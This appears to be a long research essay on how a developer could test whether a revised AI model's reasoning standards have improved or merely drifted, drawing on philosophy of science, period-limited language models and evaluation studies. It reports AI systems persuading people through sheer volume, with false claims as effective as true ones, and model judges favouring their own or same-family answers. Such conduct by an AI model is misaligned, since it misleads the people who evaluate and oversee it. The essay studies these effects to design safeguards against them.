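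The three groups disagree on two points. First, Gröger and colleagues find little evidence of global convergence, but You and colleagues find it when distances are ignored. Second, Gröger and colleagues describe the agreement that remains as local, but Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse measure and that agreement collapses when the neighbourhoods are truly small.

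Shi and colleagues argue that much of the conflict arises because the groups use tests of different strictness, and two models can pass one test and fail another. They also weaken the case for global convergence. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared, so the tree measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. The remaining shared links were more common than chance predicts, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increase with model size. After all these corrections, image and language models still agree on broad categories, and this agreement tends to grow with capability, at least among the models in the original comparison.

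### From similar encodings to shared concepts

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that agreement on broad categories doesn't show that models share concepts such as "dog" or "car", because measures of similarity cannot settle what a representation is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Suppose something inside a model becomes active when the model sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow at dusk. It could represent horses and sometimes be mistaken, or it could represent "horse or cow at dusk" and make no mistakes. Finding the same pattern in a second model doesn't settle the question for either. Similarly, two models that both group bad arguments together may be tracking clumsy prose, which often accompanies bad reasoning.

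Moral and philosophical concepts also lack the most impressive kind of evidence for convergence, which is the match between vision and language models despite their very different training data. Huh and colleagues concede that no picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", so for such ideas one can only compare models that learned from text, much of it the same text.

Searches for moral concepts inside language models have had mixed results. Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, averaged each model's representations of typical cases of care, harm and eight other moral categories, then checked whether opposites pointed in opposite directions. Care and harm pointed in broadly the same direction in 18 of 23 models, but sanctity and degradation were clearly separate in all 23. The models also did not closely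 match people's judgements of how typical an action is of its category, such as that killing is a more typical harm than slapping. The correlation between these judgements and an action's closeness to its category's average had a mean of 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion, reporting that models learn from text alone, before any training on preferred answers, to separate moral categories much as people's labels do. The two studies use different methods, and models may represent care and harm similarly only because both involve vulnerable people. Both studies compare models with ordinary human judgements, so neither shows that models are converging on better moral concepts.

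A developer could test for shared concepts more directly by collecting 1,000 arguments, 100 on each of ten topics, some of which contain known fallacies. If two models represent only the topic, an argument's ten nearest neighbours in each model will come from the 99 other arguments on that topic, and the two sets will overlap by about 10/99, or 0.10. Shuffling all 1,000 arguments would give a chance level of 0.01, which would make an overlap of 0.10 look like strong agreement. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped items need shuffles that preserve the groups, so the developer should shuffle only within topics. If the overlap were still well above chance, and the shared neighbours had the same fallacy, that would be some evidence that both models have a concept of the fallacy.

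### From shared concepts to shared standards

Models with identical concepts could still have different standards. In the earlier example with the bridge, the promise and the election, versions A and B differed only in which points they counted double. Their representations of those questions could match perfectly even though the two versions disagree about the promise.

An experiment by Li, Teng and colleagues shows that a model's judgements and its internal representations can change largely independently. They trained four models on about 250,000 human moral judgements using direct preference optimisation, a standard method that teaches a model to favour one answer over another. The models soon gave the intended moral judgement about 69–78% of the time, but the internal pattern of similarities between actions hardly changed. Its correlation with the pattern in human judgements had been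 only about 0.05 to begin with. A different method, which adjusted the representations directly, raised that correlation to between 0.24 and 0.28 but changed the models' judgements only a little. The measure averages over all layers, so it could miss a small but important change, and a developer who looked only at such averages might conclude that nothing had changed between version A and version B.

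Studies of what models decide do not supply the missing evidence either. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on 116 short moral scenarios that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Models from different companies systematically weighted values such as fairness, loyalty and authority differently, and within each company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. If larger models also have more similar representations, that similarity has not brought their moral weightings closer to the public's.

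*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), by contrast, reports correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between the value-based decisions of ten models across 3,000 dilemmas. But a model's stated values correlated only weakly with the values it applied, at 0.32 on average. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41. These figures compare scores on ten broad values, so models could match almost perfectly overall and still decide many individual dilemmas differently. The weak match between stated and applied values is another reason to record a model's verdicts rather than its stated guidelines.

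### From shared standards to correct ones

The best case for drawing philosophical conclusions from convergence starts with colour. Language models trained only on text arrange colours in roughly the way people perceive them, with similar colours close together. Huh and colleagues reproduced this finding and got a similar arrangement by counting which colours occur near each other in photographs. Text and photographs are different sources, and human perception provides a check that comes from neither model. The natural explanation is that both sources carry information about the same thing. This reasoning resembles Isaac's argument from the different ways of measuring Avogadro's constant. Huh and colleagues also connect their hypothesis with convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth.

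They also apply it to an old philosophical puzzle, whether someone born blind who gained sight could recognise by eye the shapes they knew by touch. They answer that the person could not at first but would soon learn, because touch and sight would lead to similar representations. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise uses the similarity of representations to discuss how symbols get their meaning, but argues that the Platonic version is unmotivated because events in the world are not representations, and so are not the kind of thing representations could converge to.

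A defender could extend the argument to ethics by saying that moral reasoning is one more task a general model has to do well, and that few ways of thinking serve every task at once. But a task rules out ways of thinking only through the feedback it provides. An image model that confuses dogs with sofas gets a worse score, whereas the feedback on moral questions consists of what people write and which answers they reward. A model trained on the writings of a society that accepted slavery would need to represent accurately which defences of slavery people found persuasive. It could model that society extremely well and still have no tendency to reject those defences.

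This matters less if the aim is what people would endorse on reflection. Reflection begins from the values people already have, so a model that represents them accurately would have a better starting point. The model would still need to determine where reflection leads.

Shared human data would produce most of the observed pattern by itself. People choose what to photograph and how to describe it, so pictures and captions would reflect the same broad categories. Koepke and colleagues give this explanation for the coarse agreement they found. More capable models would learn more of those categories and so become more alike. Models trained on the same kind of data would agree in finer detail than models trained on different kinds. Models would also learn the same popular mistakes about what makes an argument good. A developer who finds that version B's representations have become more like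 those of other advanced models should therefore give that finding a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Two of the pressures that Huh and colleagues describe could push models towards the same wrong standard. Developers often try to make systems that reason as people do, which favours human-like representations even if others would work better. Networks may also be biased towards simple fits to their data, and that bias might carry over into the principles they favour in philosophy. Nobody has shown that it does, but if it did, models from every company could share version B's preference for simplicity even if the moral truth were complicated.

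## Accepted past verdicts: does the new standard still get them right?

Besides comparing version B with other models, the developer can compare its judgements of old arguments with verdicts people already regard as settled. Nearly everyone now accepts, for example, that the nineteenth-century defences of slavery were bad arguments, and that by 1800 there was good reason to prefer Newton's mechanics to Aristotle's. The developer gives a reasoner what people knew at the time, asks which side had the better argument, and compares the answer with the accepted one.

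Failing this test is usually more informative than passing it, because most drift changes few settled verdicts. If 95% of improved standards and 80% of drifted ones would pass, a pass multiplies the odds that the standard improved rather than drifted by only about 1.2, while a failure divides them by four.

### Lakatos's count and Laudan's list

Philosophers of science developed the test in the 1970s to choose between theories of scientific method. Imre Lakatos proposed judging such a theory by how much of good scientists' practice it counts as rational. In *Beyond footnotes*, Schindler explains the proposal with Lakatos's favourite example. Astronomers found in 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain. Lakatos took Popper to be saying that scientists should reject any theory that makes a false prediction. By that rule, they should have given up Newton's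 theory, but they kept it for another 56 years, until Einstein offered a better one. Lakatos concluded that Popper's rule would turn brilliant scientists into irrational dogmatists. Lakatos's own theory allows scientists to keep a set of core ideas despite such anomalies, as long as work based on those ideas continues to make successful new predictions.

Lakatos also suggested comparing theories of method by counting the choices they can't explain as good reasoning. Historians have to explain those choices by something else, such as ambition or politics, and the better theory leaves fewer of them. He did not expect any theory to explain every choice as good reasoning, because no set of human judgements is completely rational.

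If a theory of method is scored only on how many past choices it counts as rational, a theory that approves of everything scientists ever did gets a perfect score. Laudan's 1977 version of the test avoids this by including bad reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, he listed seven clear cases, including that it was rational by 1800 to accept Newton's mechanics and reject Aristotle's, and that it was irrational after 1830 to accept the biblical chronology as a literal history of the Earth. An acceptable theory of method had to agree with such verdicts. Laudan relied on the judgement of scientifically educated people in general, whereas Lakatos had relied on elite scientists.

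### The charge of circularity

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Ernan McMullin objected that the test is circular. If we use a theory of method to choose which episodes count as good reasoning, the theory will fit those episodes.

The problem is worse if the theory also shapes how people describe the episodes. In the early nineteenth century, William Prout proposed that every element's atomic weight is a multiple of hydrogen's. Lakatos wrote as if Prout kept to this idea despite knowing that chlorine's weight was 35.5, which would make him a model of justified stubbornness. In fact Prout believed the figure was 36, as Lakatos admitted in a footnote. Kuhn called Lakatos's conception of history "philosophy fabricating examples". Kuhn later added that even honest historians must interpret their records heavily before they have any facts to report, so supporters of rival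 methods may not accept the same account of an episode.

Schindler replies that a theory of method can guide which facts a historian looks for without determining what the historian finds. For example, the philosopher Stathis Psillos argued that supporters of the caloric theory, who thought heat was a substance, did not rely on that substance being real when they explained heat and made new predictions. Hasok Chang and Kyle Stanford went back to the historical details and showed that they did rely on it, and philosophers now widely accept the correction. Kuhn agreed that better histories often make more of the evidence central, though he wanted historians to write those histories.

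This answers the charge only if someone independent describes the cases. A history of chlorine written using version B might dismiss the atomic weight of 35.5 as a measurement error because it spoils a simple pattern, and version B would then seem to agree with the evidence.

### Why Laudan gave up the test

Laudan abandoned his own test within ten years. *Laudan, Intuition and Normative Naturalism* (Sankey, 2020) sets out his reasons. If a standard's only support is that it fits certain verdicts, nobody can use it to reject those verdicts. That is true, but a standard may have other support, such as a good forecasting record. It may also fit 38 verdicts so well that it gives us reason to doubt another two. Similarly, people came to trust thermoscopes because the readings matched what they felt by touch in clear cases, and then trusted the readings over touch when the two disagreed.

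He also pointed out that people's intuitions about past episodes differ. Leaving out the disputed episodes shortens the list, and his critic Janet Kourany suggested that agreement on the rest may come from a shared education. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if social conditioning explains the agreement, there is no reason to give these verdicts special authority. If people agree because they already share a criterion of rationality, they would do better to state it than to search history for it. This worry is more serious for an AI model, because the model, its graders and the people who compile the list may all have relied on the same textbooks.

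Several rival methods may also fit the same cases. Kuhn's account of science allows scientists to keep a theory despite anomalies, so it handles Mercury as well as Lakatos's does. The philosopher Jon Dorling showed that ordinary probability theory can handle cases of this kind too. Suppose an astronomer is 90% confident in Newton's theory and, independently, 60% confident that no unseen matter near the Sun is disturbing Mercury. If both are true, Mercury can't move as observed, so the observation rules out that combination, which had a prior probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the other combinations all make the observation equally likely, confidence in Newton should fall only to 0.36/0.46, or 78%, while confidence that nothing is disturbing Mercury should fall to 0.06/0.46, or 13%. Agreement with the accepted verdict on Mercury is therefore no reason to prefer Lakatos's method to Kuhn's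 or Dorling's. Choosing between them requires episodes on which they disagree.

Laudan's final reason, from 1987, was that past scientists had different aims and beliefs, so whether they acted rationally is a separate question from whether a method is sound. A related danger is judging past reasoning by its results. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Some explained the oddities in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, did not exist. Anyone who judges by results will praise the first inference and condemn the second, though the reasoning was much the same. A developer can reduce this problem by giving the reasoner the evidence and aims of the period and asking only how good the argument was.

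Laudan turned instead to normative naturalism, but that approach needs a record of successes. Ethics has no such record, so a developer still needs accepted verdicts in that field, despite their faults.

### Reversals and losses

A perfect score should not be the goal, because some accepted verdicts are probably wrong. If two of 40 are mistaken, an ideal reasoner will match 38, while one who has memorised the list will match all 40. Lakatos also said that a good theory of method might lead people to revise verdicts they had accepted.

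When the new standard reverses an accepted verdict, the developer therefore has to check whether it shows what was wrong with that verdict (an explained reversal) or just gets the case wrong (a plain loss). Prout's hypothesis that atomic weights are whole numbers went through an explained reversal. Nineteenth-century chemists had good reason to think that chlorine, with a measured weight of about 35.5, refuted it. Early in the twentieth century, physicists discovered that about three quarters of chlorine atoms weigh about 35 and the rest about 37, which averages to 35.5. Prout's whole numbers were thus roughly right for single atoms, and the chemists' measurement was right for a mixture. The explanation also implied that other elements with weights far from whole numbers should be mixtures, which physicists could check. Someone who had dismissed the measurement in 1850 because whole numbers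 are simpler would have ended up closer to the truth about atoms, but only by luck.

Version B's verdict on promises to the dead needs the same scrutiny. One possible explanation under version B is that breaking such a promise seems to wrong the dead person only because it usually harms the living, who need to trust that others will keep promises to them. If so, the sense that the dead person is wronged should weaken when no living person could ever find out or lose anything. If people feel it just as strongly in those cases, the explanation fails and the developer should count the verdict as a loss. If it does weaken, the explanation accounts for at least part of the feeling that version B rejects.

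### Ways to get a good score without a good standard

A new standard can pass most easily if the accepted verdicts are written into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deliberately silly criterion that lists the accepted cases of rational and irrational science and gives no verdict on anything else. It satisfies Laudan's test perfectly. A less obvious version would be a guideline for a model to prefer simple principles, except about wills, deathbed promises and any other subjects the model had been getting wrong. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means matching the known cases so closely that the fit doesn't carry over to new ones.

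Another way is to choose the list after seeing the answers. Suppose there are 60 candidate cases. Both versions are right on 30, both are wrong on 10, only version A is right on 10, and only version B is right on the other 10. The versions are equally good, with 40 right answers each. But someone who drops the 10 cases that only version A got right and the 10 that both got wrong will report that version B got 40 out of 40 and version A only 30. A person who already believes in version B may do this sincerely, finding a case "unclear" whenever version B gets it wrong.

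Lakatos had a similar problem when he counted the Mercury episode as a new success for his theory of method. Schindler objects that it is unclear what was new about it, since the theory seems almost designed for such cases. A better test would use evidence that nobody had seen when Lakatos devised the theory. For example, if the theory implied that scientists should have been losing faith in a research programme by a certain date, a historian might then find letters showing that they were.

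The example below applies the same idea to the two versions. While revising the guidelines, the developer checked version B against 40 accepted verdicts. A colleague withheld another 20 until the developer had finished the revision.

| Accepted verdicts | Version A matches | Version B matches |
|---|---|---|
| 40 known cases | 34 (85%) | 38 (95%) |
| 20 sealed cases | 15 (75%) | 14 (70%) |

The sealed cases may be harder, since version A also did worse on them. But version A fell by 10 percentage points and version B by 25. If version B's 10-point lead were real, it should have matched about 17 of the sealed verdicts. It matched 14, and with a true success rate of 85% it would do that badly or worse only about 7% of the time. Exactly 14 matches are about 3.7 times as likely at the 75% rate version A achieved as at 85% (a likelihood ratio of about 0.27 for a real lead of that size).

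A difference of one case in 20 is too small to show that version B is worse than version A. Even version B's lead on the known cases could be luck. If the versions differed on only four of those cases and version B was right on all four, that is like four coin tosses all landing the same way, which happens one time in eight. A developer without sealed cases would have seen only version B's 38 against version A's 34, and would probably have concluded that version B was better.

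### Models that have not read the verdicts

Sealing the list stops the developer from fitting the guidelines to it, but a modern model has read about slavery, Newton and probably most other cases anyone would choose, so it can recite the accepted verdict without applying its standard. Telling it to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), in a survey of research on economic uses of language models, cites a finding by Li and others that a model given this instruction is still 52% short of true ignorance.

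Some researchers have instead trained models only on text from before a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on text from 1700 to 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and lists other model families, such as ChronoGPT, which has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024.

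These models do seem to lack most information about later events. Luo and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to descriptions of events from 1700 to 2025. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern model showed no such drop. The researchers also asked the models to explain particular events and had a modern model mark the answers. The table gives the share of events for which each model gave some correct information, even if it got the year wrong.

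| Model, with last year of intended training text | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie (1930) | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (1913) | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 (1900) | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The low figures in the last column are less reassuring than they look, because the models also know little about the events they were supposed to learn about. TypewriterLM could explain only about a fifth of the earlier events. If its training text covered 3% of later events as thoroughly as it covered the earlier ones, we would expect it to score about 0.6% (3% × 20.3%), which is what Luo and colleagues found. A larger model trained on the same text might show more knowledge of later events that had leaked in.

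Later text gets into the training data in many ways. Old books come with modern introductions and footnotes, and files have the wrong dates. Levine and colleagues found that modern software for transcribing scanned pages sometimes inserts modern facts. Facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency leaked into an earlier version of talkie, and facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany leaked into the current one. Luo and colleagues traced a leak in TypewriterLM to library records that date all issues of a journal by its first year, so an issue from the 1960s could be included as a text from before 1913. Through this leak, the model picked up information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act, which would spoil a moral test. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, even the standard version of GPT-1900 includes some data from after 1900.

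Leaks also occur when developers teach a model to hold a conversation. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) therefore counts a text as seen if it appears in either the original training data or the later instruction data. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers during this stage, and they acknowledge that such feedback inevitably makes the model's behaviour more modern. An early version wrote in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues were stricter and allowed only answers made up of words from an old source passage plus a few common function words. They still warn that later social values may have leaked in, because testing whether a model knows about particular events would not reveal them.

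Researchers have proposed testing whether such models can make discoveries from after their cutoff. Levine and colleagues repeat a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, but they report no such test. They found that talkie, after seeing example programs, could write very simple ones in Python, a language invented about sixty years after its cutoff. In the best example, it turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. GPT-1900 has a "discovery RL" training stage, but it is for physics. The model card *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* explains that the conversations used to prepare the physics models exclude strong opinions and moral judgements that were inappropriate to the period.

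None of these projects reports a test on a philosophical or moral discovery. The closest is a set of benchmarks in *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Qiu and colleagues trained two models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first on texts from that century, then scored the models' values on 19 dimensions. One benchmark presents an AI with values from successive centuries and measures how close it comes to the values of later ones. A method that followed each century in turn, without extrapolating, scored best. Qiu and colleagues call their results exploratory and say that the century models are limited in how well they reflect historical trends in values.

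ProgressGym is also unsuitable for distinguishing improvement from drift. All its century models started from Llama 3, which was trained on modern text, so even the thirteenth-century model started with information about later centuries. The benchmark counts closeness to later values as progress, so an AI that predicted a change in values would get full marks even if the change were only a matter of fashion.

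A cleaner philosophical test might use the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, since the counterexamples to it became famous in 1963. The developer could give talkie the definition and see whether it finds a counterexample. Bertrand Russell described a similar case in 1912, so even this test is not entirely clean. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because these models are still weak. On a set of easy school science questions, TypewriterLM got 43.3% right, while a smaller modern model got 77.4%.

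### A procedure

Until better historical models exist, the developer will have to test versions A and B on cases that may appear in their training data. People who had no part in revising the guidelines should collect the cases, include bad arguments as well as good ones, and describe each case from documents of the period. They should then divide the cases at random into an open list and a sealed one. Without random division, a lower score on the sealed cases could be due to either overfitting or harder cases, as in the worked example.

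Each case needs a twin with one decisive fact changed, to detect verdicts that a model has memorised. In 1847 the physician Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors in a Vienna maternity ward disinfect their hands, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. In the twin, deaths fall just as much in another ward where nobody disinfected anything. A model that applies a standard of evidence should then stop crediting the disinfectant, but one that remembers Semmelweis may still credit it. Both versions should replace the real names and places.

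The cases should also come from several traditions, chosen by people who know each one. In the eighth century, the Indian Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara described someone who mistakes a swarm of flies for smoke and concludes, correctly, that there is a fire below. This is another justified true belief that seems not to be knowledge. When traditions with little contact reach the same verdict, a shared education is less likely to explain the agreement. The developer should report the score for each tradition separately, because a version that does well only on cases from English-language textbooks has probably just learned the textbooks.

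Exceptions added to the guidelines during the revision should carry a penalty, and a simple one is to subtract one match for each. An exception that fixes a single case then gains nothing, and one that fixes five gains four. If version B's new guidelines add four exceptions, its 38 matches on the open list become 34, the same as version A's. This penalty covers only written exceptions. A trained model may also have unwritten ones, which the sealed list is more likely to expose.

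Twenty sealed cases are too few. If exactly one version is right on a fifth of the cases, the developer needs about 150 sealed cases (7.85 × (0.2 − 0.1²)/0.1²) for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 10 percentage points. Laudan found only seven verdicts that he considered clear enough to list. A developer who wants 150 will have to include some less certain verdicts, and should expect an improved standard to overturn more of these than of the clear ones.

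When the answers are in, people who don't know which version produced them should sort the mismatches into explained reversals and plain losses. It is fairest to remove explained reversals from both versions' scores. Suppose one of version B's six mismatches in the worked example is an explained reversal, and version A had matched the accepted verdict in that case. Both versions then score 14 out of 19. The sealed list can be used only once, because anyone who revises version B after reading these results will be fitting it to them.

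## Endorsement by the earlier self: would the old reasoner approve?

Since the developer kept version A runnable, they can also show it the new guidelines and ask whether it approves. Version B's approval is almost no evidence of improvement, because nearly any standard looks good to a reasoner who already holds it. People who join a cult usually come to think that joining was wise, though many would have been horrified beforehand to learn what they would soon believe. Asking the earlier self catches changes that look good only after they have happened. If the aim is what people would endorse on reflection, as Carlsmith proposes, a change that earlier selves reject even after careful thought has probably moved away from that aim.

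However, any other weighting of intuition and simplicity looks like a mistake by version A's old standard. Version A's approval can therefore be informative only if version A can find a fault in its own present view.

### Taylor's argument from transitions

In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor rejects the assumption that people can settle a dispute rationally only by criteria both sides accept. Deep disagreements rarely have such criteria. Developing an idea of Alasdair MacIntyre's, he proposes examining the move from one view to the other, and counts it as a gain if people can explain it as one and nobody could explain moving back as a gain equally plausibly.

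He describes three ways to show this. One is to show that the new view explains why the old one kept running into difficulties. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they searched for whatever kept pushing a cannonball after it left the gun. In Galileo's physics, a moving body needs no push to keep going, which explains why the search failed.

At other times the new view succeeds in a way that the old one can't explain. According to Taylor, the picture of the world behind science before Galileo implied that practical know-how would never achieve much, and modern technology proved that wrong. Defenders of the older science could dismiss better machines as irrelevant to its aim, which was to find humanity's proper place in a meaningful order, but they, unlike their opponents, would still have to explain why the technology worked. Taylor thinks the debate would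 have been a stand-off before either side had results.

The third way is the most useful for philosophy, because it doesn't depend on comparing results. If we know that a change of view came from removing a contradiction, clearing up a confusion or noticing a relevant factor, we can expect the new view to be better before we test it. Taylor's example is Joe, who isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he resents her and has vaguely assumed that nobody can love and resent the same person. When he realises that people can, he becomes sure that he loves her. He could return to his old view only by becoming confused again, which nobody could present to him as progress.

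Taylor claims only that "whatever is ultimately true, Y is better than X", where X is the old view and Y the new one. That is enough for the developer, who needs to know only whether version B reasons better than version A, though both may be far from ideal.

### Who decides that an error is gone?

Another of Taylor's examples shows the weakness of the argument. Pete screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings because he half-consciously believes that the eldest child deserves more. When he recognises this belief he rejects it, and he regards the change as moral growth. But his parents described his feelings this way first, and Pete adopted their description later. A boy whose parents had simply worn him down might tell the same story with the same conviction. Taylor also accepts that in such cases people discover the error only as they change. Pete therefore couldn't have confirmed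 the error beforehand, and his later judgement of the change isn't neutral.

The developer should look for errors that version A can confirm by its own standard. Contradictions are the easiest. Suppose version A's recorded answers include both that breaking a promise to the dead wrongs them and that nobody can wrong a person who no longer exists. Version A can see that it must give up one of these claims, but it could give up either. The decision to keep the general principle comes from the disputed preference for simplicity, so removing the contradiction is an improvement but doesn't show that the preference is one.

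Overlooked factors are harder to judge. A defender of version B might say that version A ignored our habit of imagining the dead as still around. A defender of version A might reply that version B ignores interests that outlast a life, such as a novelist's interest in what happens to her unfinished manuscripts. Moving in either direction then looks like correcting an oversight, so the asymmetry Taylor relies on disappears.

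The developer can test for this by showing version B the best possible case for going back to version A. If version B approves of going back about as readily as version A approved of going forward, the two approvals together give no reason to prefer either version. This test is fairer than asking either version whether the other was confused, because calling the other confused often assumes that one's own standard is correct.

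### What to ask the earlier version

The developer should ask version A whether it approves both before and after explaining the reasons for the change. Before the explanation, version A sees only the new guidelines and the 46 answers that changed, so it may reject a good revision because the results look odd. The explanation gives it a fair chance to understand the revision, but also gives version B a chance to influence its judgment. If version A approves only after the explanation, it should identify which of its old answers it now considers mistaken and why, so that the developer can check those reasons on new cases.

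An earlier self may also reject a real improvement because it doesn't yet understand the reasoning behind it. Suppose 1% of people have a disease and a test for it is right 99% of the time. A doctor who has never learned about base rates will think a positive result means a 99% chance of disease, and will reject a standard that puts the chance at 50%. But of every 10,000 people, 100 have the disease and 99 of them test positive, while 99 of the 9,900 healthy people also test positive, so only half of the positive results are correct. The doctor already accepts each step of this calculation, so a few minutes of explanation may be enough to win her approval.

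Some gains are harder to explain to the earlier reasoner. Taylor says that in many cultures people can't imagine their own way of life as one possibility among many. He says that getting them "over this hump" may take more than argument, but that those who get over it understand the human condition better. He may well be right, but a cult could also tell its recruits that they will understand once they have joined.

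The developer can test whether version A can follow the case for a revision by planting errors in arguments of similar difficulty and asking version A to find them. If it misses most of them, its approval or rejection is weak evidence of whether the revision is an improvement.

Seeking approval for one small revision at a time makes each change easier to follow, but the approved changes can add up to a large one. Suppose there are 20 revisions, each of which alters a random 5% of the verdicts and is approved by the version just before it. A given verdict has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of never changing, so on average only about 72 of the 200 original answers stay the same throughout.

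A few of the other answers will have changed and then changed back. If all the questions are yes-or-no, the final version agrees with the original on (1 + 0.9²⁰)/2, or about 56%, of them, compared with 50% for two people tossing coins. If no answer ever changes back, agreement falls to 36%. This can happen without any deception, because each approver compares the new version only with itself, and by the twentieth step the approver's own standard has changed 19 times. The developer should therefore explain the change in small steps but ask the original version about the whole change.

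Version A may itself be the product of earlier drift, so its predecessors are worth asking too. Asking thirty copies of version A would add little, because copies of one model share most of their errors, as they did when estimating quantities. Older versions also share much of their training with version A, but if one of them objects to something version A accepts, the developer has found a part of the change to examine more closely.

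### Persuasion

An explanation can win approval without giving good reasons, and AI systems are now very good at this. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a June preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI systems with human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had done about eight hours of paid research.

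The AIs changed people's ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to an AI gave 21.3p more and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6p more.

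The AIs' advantage seems to come from saying more. They wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AIs write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AIs did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People also barely noticed them. The share of false claims correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the other party had lied or made things up.

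These experiments tested people's views on British policy, and a model judging a change in its guidelines may respond differently. The results apply more directly when the earlier self is a person, such as a philosopher who changes her standards after months of discussion with an AI. In either case, someone should check the facts in the argument for the new standard and limit the argument's length, because a long argument with many claims may win approval even if most of them are weak.

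It also helps to ask again later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again contacted participants in the policy experiments, typically ten months after the conversation. The effect of talking to an AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A person's approval right after a persuasive conversation is therefore a poor guide to what she will think next year. A model that starts every conversation afresh won't show this fading, so the developer can instead give a fresh copy of version A the main reasons in a few plain sentences and see whether they are enough for it to approve.

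### Order effects among philosophers

Even without a persuader, approval can depend on the order in which someone sees the cases. Some philosophers hoped that their expertise would protect them from this. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this hope the expertise defence and notes that it was easy to test. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested it twice.

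Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first study, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), found that the order in which moral cases were presented affected philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. It also affected which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect, which says that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Philosophers who saw the runaway-trolley case with the switch before the one with the push endorsed the doctrine 62% of the time, compared with 46% for those who saw the push first. Developers should worry about a similar effect, because a principle like this helps decide many later verdicts.

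Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the test with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had them in other subjects. They did not reproduce the effect of case order on endorsement of the doctrine of double effect, which 59% of philosophers endorsed after one order and 62% after the other, but order still affected verdicts on the cases. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases as morally equivalent if they saw the switch case first, compared with 56% if they saw it second.

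Wording mattered even more. Participants chose between saving a quarter of the people in danger for certain and taking a one-in-four chance of saving them all, or made a similar choice with thirds. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options were described in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when they were described in terms of lives saved.

Half the participants were told to consider other ways of describing the case and had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took nearly twice as long as the rest but showed effects of about the same size. Philosophers who said they already had stable opinions on these problems did no better. Fifteen seconds is not much time to reflect, and the results cover only two kinds of case. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised that expertise did not help.

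A developer who shows version A the 46 changed answers should therefore shuffle them between runs. A list that starts with an obvious bias, such as ignoring the difference between a thousand deaths and a million, may lead version A to discount intuitions in general before it reaches the answer about the promise to the dead.

### Models judging their own family

Version A is also a biased judge of a model that developed from it. Models tend to prefer their own answers, a bias that *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) and other studies call self-preference. This bias is hard to measure because a model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones. The solution is to have different judges rate the same answer.

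In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. All eight favoured their own answers, including some whose answers were among the weakest. Revealing the names reduced the bias by only about 0.09 places, so hiding them does not remove it.

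Versions A and B are related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether a similar bias exists within model families. They used four older families, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, and no model judged its own answers. Answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from judges in the other three. Controlling for human opinions of which answer was better did not reduce the effect.

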